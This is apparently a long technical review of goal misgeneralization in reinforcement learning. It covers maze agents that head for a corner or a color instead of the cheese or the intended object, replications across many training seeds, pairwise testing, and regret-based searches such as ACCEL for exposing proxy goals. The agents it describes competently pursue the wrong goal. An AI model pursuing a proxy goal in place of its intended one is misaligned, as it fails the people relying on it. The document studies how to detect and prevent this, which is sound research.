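The figure of four squares applies only to this arrangement. The network had trained in mazes with walls, and the cheese lay in the corner opposite its training region, where the earlier results suggest it would be least attractive. This experiment also can't show whether the number of steps or the straight-line distance matters, because the two keep the same ratio along the diagonal. Four squares along it are 8 steps, or about 5.7 squares in a straight line.

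### Would a stronger agent simply find the cheese?

A commenter on the team's posts argued that the network was too weak to support conclusions about more capable agents. With enough training, a larger or differently designed network might learn an explicit method for finding paths. It might then get the cheese far more often, and "it wants the cheese" would predict its behavior better than a description based on competing influences.

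A member of the team replied that the network was already strong enough for its task. Agents of this kind reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Another member had retrained networks of the same design and seen similar behavior. Even the agent trained with a 15×15 region, which often covers the whole maze, sometimes went to the top-right corner instead of the cheese. The first member conceded that this type of network is poorly suited to learning an explicit search.

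This reply answers the complaint about size quite well. An agent that already collects nearly all the reward in training can gain little more there from extra capacity, so training would push a larger network hardly any harder to seek distant cheese. The reply applies less well to other designs, which might generalize differently after the same training.

The commenter then proposed a test with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to train a policy, and offered even odds that such an agent would get the cheese more than 90% of the time. The team member expected it to learn faster but still miss the cheese sometimes, and would have been somewhat surprised by a rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. They discussed a bet, but their discussion did not lead to an experiment.

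Another participant in the discussion thought the simplicity of the training task was a more likely cause than the size of the network. The commenter predicted that a change to the training, perhaps only a slight one, would produce an agent that simply seeks the cheese. If the cheese had also appeared in the bottom-right corner, or on 25 squares scattered over the maze instead of 25 squares in one corner, the agent might nearly always find it. The team member doubted that most small changes would be enough, but mostly agreed about scattering the squares, which they thought had a good chance of producing something closer to a general cheese-seeker. Training one agent with 25 scattered squares and another with a 5×5 block would test the effect of scattering, because only the arrangement of the squares would differ.

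## Crossing features and repeating the training: color against shape

In the cheese mazes, an agent could pursue an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues ruled out place in their second maze game by moving the target, a yellow diagonal line, to a different location in each level. In the test, they replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent took the gem in 89% of 102 episodes. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the preference. The researchers concluded that the agent had generalized by color rather than shape, and they reported consistent behavior across several training seeds.

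In an earlier version of the experiment, the team trained an agent on a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always took the star, so the preference for color seemed to hold for other shapes too, although the object with the familiar shape was red in both versions.

### Lines that vanished

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce the result with the original code and found a problem with the images. The game draws each level at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, a square is then only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking removed the line completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The objects that remained were often only a few colored pixels, with little recognizable shape.

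Suppose that an agent cares about neither color nor shape. It goes to whichever object it can see, and it picks at random when it sees both or neither. Its chance of taking the gem is

P(gem) = ½ + ½ × [P(gem visible) − P(line visible)] = ½ + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.65

The fair comparison for the 89% is therefore about 65% rather than 50%. Vanishing lines explain only part of the result. The yellow line also vanished in training, so the agent may have learned a fallback for finding an invisible target, such as following the left wall. Two smaller flaws were that the gem and the training line were slightly different yellows and that the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

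Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze without these problems. It always has 5×5 squares, so both objects stay visible after shrinking. They redrew the objects in pure colors, with red, green and blue values of either 0 or 255. They also removed dead ends, so an agent never has to cross one object to reach the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

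The first agent trained on the yellow line still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. A tester who stopped after that agent would have had more reason than before to believe in a preference for color over shape.

### One hundred agents and three lines

The researchers then trained 100 agents that differed only in their training seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other, and skill by average episode length. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random needed 96. To estimate how often agents hit an object by accident, the researchers used an invisible one. An agent heading for a visible line stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted a rate of 80% as a full preference.

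Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference but still moved competently. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. With a blue line, the agents chose the gem, but some became much less competent.

Neither simple account predicts this. An agent pursuing yellow objects should have shown no preference for a green line over a red one, and an agent pursuing lines should have ignored their color. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a better explanation in how the agent receives an image, as three grids of numbers, or channels, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue, so a network can find a yellow line by using only the red channel or only the green one.

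The idea is easiest to follow in a maze with a black background, where an object is visible only in the channels that make up its color.

| Choice in the test | Agent that relies on the red channel | Agent that relies on the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees both | Sees only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees only the gem |
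| Red line or green line | Sees only the red line | Sees only the green line |

In such a maze, both channels show the training line equally well, so an agent can earn the same reward using either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the choice of channel arbitrary, and it can change with the training seed.

The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colors were unevenly spread across the three channels. The researchers suspected this was why the red and green lines had given such different results. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split about evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels.

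This also explains why the original result looked consistent across training seeds. With a red line in a textured maze, nearly every seed produces an agent that takes the gem, so more training runs alone would not have exposed the problem. Adding a green line but testing only one agent would have suggested a preference for color or for shape, depending on the seed.

### What the channel leaves unexplained

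If preferences depend only on the color channel, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because an agent that relies on the green channel can't detect the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with a regression across the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. An agent's preference in one test accounted for 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75), a weaker relationship than they had expected.

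Measurement noise can explain little of the remaining 44%. Each test used 1,000 levels, so the standard error of each agent's preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, and the agents differed by far more than that. Something besides the choice of channel must therefore vary between them.

Shape is an obvious candidate to explain why an agent would prefer the green line to the yellow gem. The two are equally bright in the green channel, so brightness in that channel can't explain the preference, but the line has the shape that brought reward in training. One agent, which the researchers call Agent-8894 after its training seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that relied only on the green channel would have put the red line last. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that Agent-8894 may have learned the shape and also prefer green, though less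 strongly.

In another experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the target. They expected no goal misgeneralization because the agents had no choice of channel. But when these agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. They had no explanation for the split.

Avoidance may partly explain the agents' choices. Some agents trained on the red line chose it over a green or blue line more than 80% of the time. That is more than expected even from an agent that always prefers red, if it sometimes steps on the other object by accident. The researchers suspect that these agents treated the unfamiliar colors as walls. An agent that avoids green might also avoid a yellow line, because yellow contains green. A tester who offers two objects can easily mistake avoidance of one for a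 desire for the other.

### One agent in five hundred

To look for rare behavior, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, on a black background. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in single-channel colors, and it was strongly drawn to purple lines. Two other agents didn't prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.

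Agent-439's preference is almost certainly real, since the researchers measured it over 1,000 levels, but one agent is too few to estimate well how common such agents are. With one case among 512 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. Agents that are unusual in any way are more common, and the researchers list ten among the 512, though they think one is probably a statistical artifact.

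If one agent in 500 has a particular unusual preference, the probability of finding at least one such agent in n training runs is

P(at least one) = 1 − (499/500)ⁿ

With 100 runs this is only about 18%. Raising it to 95% requires

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.998 ≈ 1,500

In the simplified maze, 1,500 runs would take about 1,000 hours on one graphics processor. At the original 40 hours per run, they would take 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years. Even with that many runs, a tester who never offered the agents a white gem and a yellow line would miss a preference like Agent-439's. Failing to find such a preference in one network is therefore limited evidence about the next one trained in the same way.

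### Testing every combination

A test with one gem and a few lines covers only a small part of what an agent might encounter. A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen features. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used this design to study image classifiers. In training, color, shape and size always changed together, so a network could use any of them to find the right class. The test broke up these combinations. If a small blue triangle has the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the color of class 3, the network's answer shows which feature it used.

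Scimeca and colleagues scored each network on every feature separately, as if that feature alone determined the right answer. With three classes, a network that uses only color scores 100% for color and 33.3% for each of the other features. For simple shapes on a black background, all three types of network they tried scored nearly 100% for color. When they removed color as a clue, the networks used size instead. They attribute this order to simplicity, much as the forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* did for goals.

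Brown and Young crossed four colors with six shapes to make the 24 objects they used to test their maze agents. Green and two of the shapes never appeared in a training goal, so the tests also covered unfamiliar features.

The object scores were calculated with the Elo system used in chess, and they predicted 89.73% of the held-out choices, excluding near-ties. Because every color appears with every shape, the average score of all the crosses, for example, is a fair measure of how much an agent values that shape.

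On average, shape influenced the agents more than color did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the weakest. But this order didn't hold for every goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Earlier training also affected the agents' preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent valued the shared feature more and learned less about the new feature. For instance, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. A tester should therefore include the goals of earlier training stages among the candidates,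 even if the latest stage never rewarded them.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences without observing that agent at all. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces a network with 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by its color and shape. There are ten possible features, four colors and six shapes.
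2. Calculate the object's value from the ten numbers and a table, S, which describes how readily agents learn each feature and how much learning one feature affects the others.
3. Convert values into probabilities. The agent can choose either object or neither, and an object's probability is proportional to e^value. Choosing neither always has a value of 0.
4. Simulate each training stage with 100 small changes to the ten numbers, each of which makes the agent more likely to reach that stage's goal. A penalty on certainty, with strength τ, keeps this probability below 100%. The next stage starts from wherever the numbers ended up.
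5. Compare the predictions with the choices of real agents, then adjust S, τ and the starting value to reduce the errors.

The last step fits one set of 57 quantities for all 298 agents in the full study. Some of these agents trained with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward.

When there is no distractor, Brown and Young can calculate where the simulation settles. Each stage brings the value of its goal to 1/τ. Their fitted τ is 0.698, so this value is about 1.43, which gives the agent about an 81% chance of reaching the goal when it is the only object. If all values start at zero, training on goal g gives another object o the value

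value(o) = (1/τ) × similarity(o, g) / similarity(g, g)

The similarity between o and g is a sum of entries from a table derived from S, with one entry for each pairing of a feature of o with a feature of g. The similarity of a red cross to itself is 12.57, to a blue cross 7.87, and to a red diamond 3.66. Training on a red cross therefore gives a blue cross a value of about 0.90 and a red diamond about 0.42, so shape outweighs color. After training on a red diamond, a blue diamond and a red cross both have a value of about 0.60, so neither color nor shape clearly outweighs the other.

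The same calculation shows how an earlier goal can interfere with a later one. Training on a red diamond first gives a red cross 42% of its target value. A second stage on the red cross then only has to add the other 58%, so the agent learns less about crosses. If the first goal is a blue diamond instead, the second stage has to build up the red cross's whole value, but the blue diamond still keeps about 91% of its own. Nothing discourages the old goal, because it never appears in the second stage.

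Brown and Young scored the predictions with a standard measure of the difference between predicted and observed probabilities. A perfect prediction scores 0. They compared their method with a version that considers only the last training stage and with a guess that gives every outcome the same probability.

| What they predicted | Latent policy gradients | Last stage only | Equal guess |
|---|---|---|---|
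| Agents used to fit the method | 0.151 | 0.204 | 0.368 |
| Agents with held-out training histories | 0.153 | 0.207 | 0.368 |
| Two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents | 0.185 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| Agents trained with distractors, after fitting to agents trained without | 0.154 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

The method did almost as well on unseen training histories as on the ones used for fitting. Even when fitted only to agents with one training goal, it had about half the error of guessing on agents with two. For comparison, scores fitted directly to each agent's observed choices had an error of 0.092. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full method on unseen histories, with an error of 0.155, so order had only a small effect on average.

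The main weakness is that Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this. That is reasonable for averages across agents, but if an unusual seed changed one agent's behavior, the prediction for that agent would look wrong, and nobody could tell whether the method or the seed was responsible.

### Why one study found color and the other shape

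Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced their agents' choices mostly to color channels, while Brown and Young found that shape mattered more. Both studies used convolutional networks, a standard design for images, and the same training algorithm, so the objects and backgrounds more likely caused the difference.

On a black background, changing a line from red to green moves it from the red channel to the green one. An agent that relies on the red channel can no longer detect the line, however well it has learned the shape. Brown and Young's maze has black walls and some black objects, so its floor must be lighter. On a white floor, a red cross and a blue cross appear as identical dark marks in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel would treat them alike and appear to prefer shape. This explanation is only an inference from the two designs. Running Brown and Young's 24 objects on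 a black floor with lighter walls would test it.

Studies of image classifiers also suggest that the background matters. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues showed a network an object, a second object that matched its shape, and a third that matched its color. The network chose the shape match 68% of the time for photographs from psychology experiments, which had varied backgrounds, and 97% of the time for pictures from the web on white backgrounds. The two sets also contained different objects, so the background may not be the only reason for the difference. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that every model's preference for shape grew stronger as background textures became less prominent. Scimeca and colleagues, who found an overwhelming preference for color, used black backgrounds.

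The seed and the choice of objects also affect whether an agent prefers shape or color. Ritter and colleagues found that the strength of the shape preference varied greatly between networks that differed only in their seed, although they classified images almost equally well. Brown and Young's average also includes exceptions, such as the agent trained on a red diamond, which preferred color. A tester therefore can't infer the preference from the type of network and has to test the agent with the objects and backgrounds it will encounter.

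### The cost of combinations

Brown and Young could test every pair of objects because they crossed only two features. The number of objects is the product of the number of values each feature can take, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of objects.

| Features | Objects | Pairs of objects | Episodes per agent, at 100 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 colors, 6 shapes | 24 | 276 | 27,600 |
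| 4 colors, 6 shapes, 3 sizes | 72 | 2,556 | 255,600 |
| 4 colors, 6 shapes, 3 sizes, 3 textures | 216 | 23,220 | 2,322,000 |

Software testers face the same growth in the number of tests and often use pairwise testing. They choose a small set of tests in which every pair of settings, such as a moved coin and a permeable wall, occurs together at least once. With ten features that can each be on or off, a full factorial design needs 1,024 tests, but six are enough to cover every pair.

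In CoinRun, for example, a tester might vary the coin's position, the wall and the coin's color. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Coin's position | Wall | Coin's color |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | End | Solid | Original |
| B | End | Permeable | Changed |
| C | Middle | Solid | Changed |
| D | Middle | Permeable | Original |

Test D is the combination that separated the goals of reaching the coin, moving right and staying at the wall. The plan leaves out a repainted coin in the middle of a level with a permeable wall, so it would miss any behavior that appears only there. Also, if an agent runs past the coin in test C, the tester can't tell from that test alone whether the coin's position or its new color was responsible.

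Pairwise testing relies on the observation that most failures depend on only a few settings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports in *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* that one or two settings cause most software failures, and that nearly all failures involve no more than six. But NIST's *DOs and DON'Ts of testing* warns that 30% or more of the faults testers need to find may involve three settings. NIST also reports that in several studies, testing all combinations of four to six settings found every fault that exhaustive testing found. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) point out that testers can't know in advance how many settings they must combine to trigger every fault.

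These figures come from ordinary software, and a trained network may not follow the same pattern. Brown and Young's results give some idea of how much combinations of features matter for their maze agents. Adding a value for color to a value for shape predicted scores with an error of 0.125, compared with 0.092 for giving each object its own score and 0.368 for guessing. Color and shape considered separately therefore accounted for about 88% of the improvement that individual object scores made over guessing. Most of the rest presumably reflects particular combinations of color and shape, although individual scores also have more freedom to fit noise.

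The color-channel result depended on the combination of line color, background and training seed. Agents with different seeds disagreed about the green line, and the contrast between the red and green lines largely disappeared on a black background. A pairwise plan might have included a green line on a textured background with only one seed, and that seed would have determined whether the tester recorded a preference for color or for shape. Adding a seed also takes the most work, because it requires training another agent, while a new color or background often requires only more test episodes.

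## Letting a search choose the settings

Each feature added to a test plan multiplies the number of combinations, and the tester still has to decide which features to include. In a search, a program does part of this work. It runs the agent in a level, scores the result, and uses the scores to decide which levels to try next. People still have to define the range of possible levels, how the program can change a level, and how results are scored.

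### Looking for the worst maze

Searching is most useful when failures are rare. If an agent fails in one level out of 100,000, a tester who picks levels at random needs about 100,000 episodes, on average, to see one failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) warns that random testing can miss failures entirely. DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* describes two alternatives. One uses an optimizer to look for situations where the agent's expected reward is lowest. The other learns from experience to predict where the agent will fail, then concentrates the tests there. According to DeepMind, these methods took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed.

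Ruderman, Everett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, searched for mazes that would defeat agents trained to navigate in 3D from a first-person view. On average, these agents did as well as people. The local search made changes to a maze and used the agent's performance to decide which changes to pursue. It found mazes where the agents failed to reach the goal, some of them surprisingly simple. Mazes that defeated one agent also defeated others, including agents with a very different network design. This suggests that the agents failed because of something they shared, perhaps the mazes they had trained on, and a tester can therefore reuse the mazes on the next agent.

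The search measured only how well an agent reached the goal, so a low score could mean either that the agent was lost or that it was heading directly for the wrong place.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, note that this search produced mazes that could not have come from the training distribution. Their own tool keeps every new environment within the limits that applied in training, which is sensible for testing how an agent will cope with the conditions it trained for. A tester looking for a proxy goal may have to go beyond those limits, because the proxy goal and the intended goal may call for the same behavior everywhere within them.

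### Searching for crashes

Much of the work on automated testing looks for accidents. In adaptive stress testing, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to a system for preventing aircraft collisions, people first define a set E of failure states, such as collisions. A reinforcement learning program then controls the simulated surroundings and looks for the most probable course of events that ends in E. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes this as

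maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

where the s terms are successive states of the simulation and the a terms are the program's actions. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method tends to find accidents that the vehicle could not have avoided, and to find the same few types repeatedly. They got a wider range of useful failures by building knowledge about driving into the search.

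Search-based testing, a broader family of methods, varies the environment or the starting situation. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, trains a classifier on a log of the environments in which the agent passed or failed during training. It then searches for new environments where the classifier rates failure as likely, and runs the agent only in the most promising ones. On a parking task, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, it found 50% more failures overall than an earlier method that picked from a large random sample. *DreamTest* (2026) points out that such a log can be out of date, because the agent may have since learned to handle environments where it once failed. It therefore reruns the final agent in the recorded environments and counts only new failures.

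A search for crashes would miss the CoinRun agent's failure, because the agent runs past the coin without dying. The search would return levels full of monsters and lava rather than an easy level with the coin on a ledge. Counting a missed coin as a failure helps only if the search can move the coin. Even then, if the coin was at the right end of every training level, the log contains no examples of an agent running past it, so Indago's classifier cannot learn from the log that the coin's position matters.

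Lee also describes differential stress testing, which looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A tester could use it to compare a suspect agent to one trained with coins in varied places. This would exclude levels that neither agent can solve. Regret is similar, but it compares the agent to the best possible policy.

### From low reward to high regret

A search that simply minimizes reward can find levels where any agent would earn little, rather than levels that expose bad behavior. In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) built a search that can use any score people choose, such as the agent's reward, its crash rate, or how equally a group of agents share their rewards. In a racing game, it found a track with many sharp corners on which the agent's reward was 0.13, compared with 0.99 on its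 best track. In another game, four agents harvested resources that grow back faster when other resources are nearby. The search reduced their average reward from 0.61 to 0.05 by spreading the resources out. But resources that far apart recover slowly whatever the agents do, so even ideal agents would presumably have earned less there.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw a more extreme form of this problem when they trained maze agents on levels chosen for their low return. For most training mixes, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels that the search collected, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents rarely received any reward to learn from, and they performed badly even in ordinary mazes.

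Regret is always 0 in such levels, so a search for high regret does not select for them. Regret is high when a mouse walks to the corner and ignores cheese it could have reached. The search can therefore detect an agent that competently does the wrong thing, even if nobody suspected beforehand that the agent would head for the corner.

### Two theorems about training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret to choose the levels an agent trains on, so that training itself discourages the proxy goal. Their theory compares ordinary training, which maximizes average return over a fixed distribution of levels, with minimax expected regret. The second objective adds an adversary, a program that searches for the mix of levels in which the current policy has the highest average regret. The goal is a policy for which the highest average regret the adversary can find is as low as possible.

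The theorems allow training to stop slightly short of its objective, by some margin ε. Returns lie between 0 and 1. A share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, meaning that some policy that is best for the proxy goal loses more than C as measured by the intended goal. The other training levels are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the share of distinguishing levels rises to β.

The first theorem says that ordinary training can fail if α is no greater than ε. In that case, there is a policy within ε of the best average training return that is best for the proxy goal in deployment and loses more than β × C there by the intended goal. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level. In non-distinguishing levels, this policy is also best for the intended goal, so it loses nothing. In distinguishing levels, it can lose at most 1, because returns can't differ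 by more than that. So

average loss in training ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 2% of the best return, or 0.02 on this scale. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can end with this policy. In deployment, where most levels are distinguishing, the same policy could lose far more. The theorem's condition is often stricter than necessary. If the policy lost 0.6 in each distinguishing training level, training could still end with it when up to about 3.3% of levels were distinguishing, since 0.033 × 0.6 is about 0.02.

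This theorem shows that a proxy-seeking policy can survive, but not that training will produce one. A policy that pursues the intended goal also meets the standard, and the theory doesn't model which of the two a network is more likely to learn.

The second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the minimax regret objective is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. The proof assumes that the policy observes the whole level. A single policy can then, in principle, act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε on the adversary's worst mix of levels, and therefore also on the deployment mix, which can't be worse.

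If ε is 0.02, a mouse that loses 0.9 in even one maze would fail this standard, because the adversary could present that maze every time. Under ordinary training, the same loss hardly matters if the maze is rare. But coming within 0.02 of the best result in the worst case is much harder than doing so on average, and the theorem doesn't provide a method for achieving it.

If the adversary can fall short of the worst mix by up to η, the guarantee weakens and the possible loss in deployment rises to ε + η. The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. If the cheese is in one of two closed boxes, for example, any mouse will sometimes open the wrong box first, so some regret is unavoidable. An adversary can keep choosing such levels, and training then gives the mouse no reason to reduce its regret in other levels below that amount. The guarantee also covers only levels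 that the adversary can choose, and in practice those depend on how people set up the search.

### Three ways to choose training levels

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments on 13×13 grids: one where the mouse's proxy goal is the top-left corner, one where it is a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. For each, they mixed two level generators, one producing mostly non-distinguishing levels and the other mostly distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also ran 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels.

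Domain randomization, the ordinary method, generates a new batch of levels from the mix, runs the agent in them, trains it on the results, and repeats.

The second method, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels and alternates at random between two kinds of round:

1. In a generating round, it draws new levels from the mix, runs the agent without training it, and estimates the agent's regret. Levels with high regret enter the store and displace those with lower regret.
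2. In a replay round, it picks levels from the store, favoring those with high regret, trains the agent on them, and updates the estimates.

On average, this method runs two generating rounds for every replay round. It can reuse a revealing level many times, but only after the generator produces one.

The third method, ACCEL, adds an editing round after each replay round. It makes 12 small random changes to the levels the agent has just trained on, estimates the agent's regret in the edited levels, and stores those with the highest regret. In the main experiments, the edits to the corner maze could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting point, but could not move the cheese. ACCEL could therefore turn one revealing level into many similar ones, but it could not turn a level with the cheese in the corner into one with the cheese elsewhere.

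The last two methods need an estimate of regret, and the researchers tried two:

max-latest = highest return the agent has ever earned in the level − its current average return

oracle-latest = best possible return in the level − the agent's current average return

The first estimate works in any environment because it uses only the agent's own results. The second requires a program that can solve the level. For the cheese mazes, this program finds the shortest path to the cheese and discounts the reward based on the path's length. For Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level.

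### Results in the three gridworlds

Agents given ordinary training misgeneralized in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that misgeneralized were still competent, earning high returns in non-distinguishing levels and scoring well on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels.

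The dish results also depended on how many input grids showed the network the dish's position. The researchers used six for the dish and only one for the cheese, to make the dish easier to learn. When the dish and the cheese had one grid each, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Extra grids for the dish made ordinary training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

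Training for longer helped a little. With 0.1% distinguishing levels in the dish maze, agents given ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match most of the regret-based methods at 200 million.

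The regret-based methods trained on distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, with one exception in Keys and Chests. In most cases, this changed what the agents learned. When 1% of generated levels were distinguishing, every regret-based method succeeded in the corner maze, where ordinary training failed. ACCEL with the exact regret calculation was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000.

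By a rough calculation, the search had very few distinguishing levels to start from in that last case. Each round used 256 parallel environments for 128 steps, so 200 million training steps correspond to about 6,100 replay rounds, and ACCEL has about as many generating rounds. If each environment received one new level per generating round, the generator produced about 1.6 million levels, of which only about 16 were distinguishing. Ordinary training would have encountered a similar number of distinguishing levels but moved on after each one, whereas ACCEL could keep them and fill its store with edited copies. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run, or 80 minutes instead of 40 for a maze agent.

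The researchers also mapped where agents succeeded in the corner maze. They ran one agent from each training setup in 122 levels with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. Agents from the more advanced methods, or from mixes with more distinguishing levels, got the cheese in more of these positions. Even some of the better agents still failed in some positions. The adversary could in principle have chosen levels with the cheese in those places, so training had not reached the ideal that the second theorem describes. Each map covers only one agent in one maze, so it can't show how common such failures are.

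### When the search misjudges regret

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the max-latest estimate. This estimate depends on the agent having done well in a level at least once. An agent was less likely to do well by chance in the distinguishing levels, because they had only three chests and the others had ten.

An invented example shows how this can mislead the search. Suppose the best possible return is 2.9 in each of two levels. The first level has many keys and few chests, and the agent wastes time on keys. It averages 1.0 and has never earned more than 1.1. The second level has few keys and many chests, and the agent averages 2.2 and has once earned 2.7.

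| Level | Best possible return | Agent's best return | Agent's average return | True regret | Max-latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many keys, few chests | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Few keys, many chests | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The search would choose the second level, although the agent's real shortfall is much larger in the first. ACCEL then adds edited copies of the levels it has wrongly chosen, which may be why it did even worse here than level replay. With the exact calculation, ACCEL succeeded in the same environment.

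This weakness matters when testers use the search on a finished agent, because an agent that consistently pursues its proxy goal gives the search no good runs for comparison. If a mouse never reaches the cheese in a maze, its best return and its average return are both 0, so the max-latest estimate of its regret is also 0. During training, the agent changes and tries different actions, so it may reach the cheese by accident. A finished agent does this less often, so its tester would need another way to find out what return was possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate this. A planner like the one in AIProbe could also estimate it if the simulator is predictable enough.

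### Edits that can move the cheese

The most important result for stress testing comes from runs in which the generator produced no distinguishing levels. Level replay can't help in those runs, because it can only reuse levels the generator has produced. ACCEL can help only if its edits can turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four sets of edits, which the table describes for the corner maze. All four make 12 changes to a level, and α is again the share of the generator's levels that are distinguishing.

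| Version of ACCEL | What the edits do to the cheese | Can they create distinguishing levels when α is 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (used in the main experiments) | Leave it where it is | No |
| Constant | The last edit puts it in a random place with probability α and in the corner otherwise | No |
| Binomial | Each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of moving it, with the same odds as in the constant version | No |
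| Unrestricted | The last edit always puts it in a random place | Yes |

When α was 0, only the unrestricted version filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralization, and it did so with either estimate of regret. The other three versions used the same training algorithm and score, but they never had a level in which going to the corner was a mistake.

When the generator produced some distinguishing levels, the identity version did better than the constant one, although its edits could never move the cheese. If the cheese was already away from the corner, it stayed there, so every edited copy was useful. The constant version put the cheese back in the corner with probability 1 − α, which undid most of the progress. The binomial version left the cheese alone about 35% of the time, or (11/12)¹², and its results fell between the other two.

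The unrestricted version's success is less impressive because its edits could move the cheese, which made revealing levels easy to find. The grid has 169 squares, about a quarter of them walls, so a random move puts the cheese somewhere other than the corner more than 99% of the time. The important decision was to include that edit, and a tester who suspected the corner would have made the same change by hand.

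A person could include the edit without suspecting the corner, for example by letting the search change everything the generator can vary. This would improve on testing one suspected goal at a time, but the generator might not vary the feature that matters. The CoinRun generator that Cobbe and colleagues built always puts the coin at the far right, so a search over its random choices would never move the coin. Somebody had to rewrite the game before the coin could appear elsewhere.

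The search can sometimes reveal a proxy goal in an unexpected way. In the monster gridworld, the researchers exposed the agent's excessive preference for shields by making episodes longer. A search that couldn't change the episode length could still expose this preference if it could remove the monsters, because collecting shields would then waste time from the start. Allowing a wide range of edits is therefore useful even when nobody knows which one will matter. If the search could change neither the episode length nor the number of monsters, it might never find a level where preferring shields was clearly a mistake.

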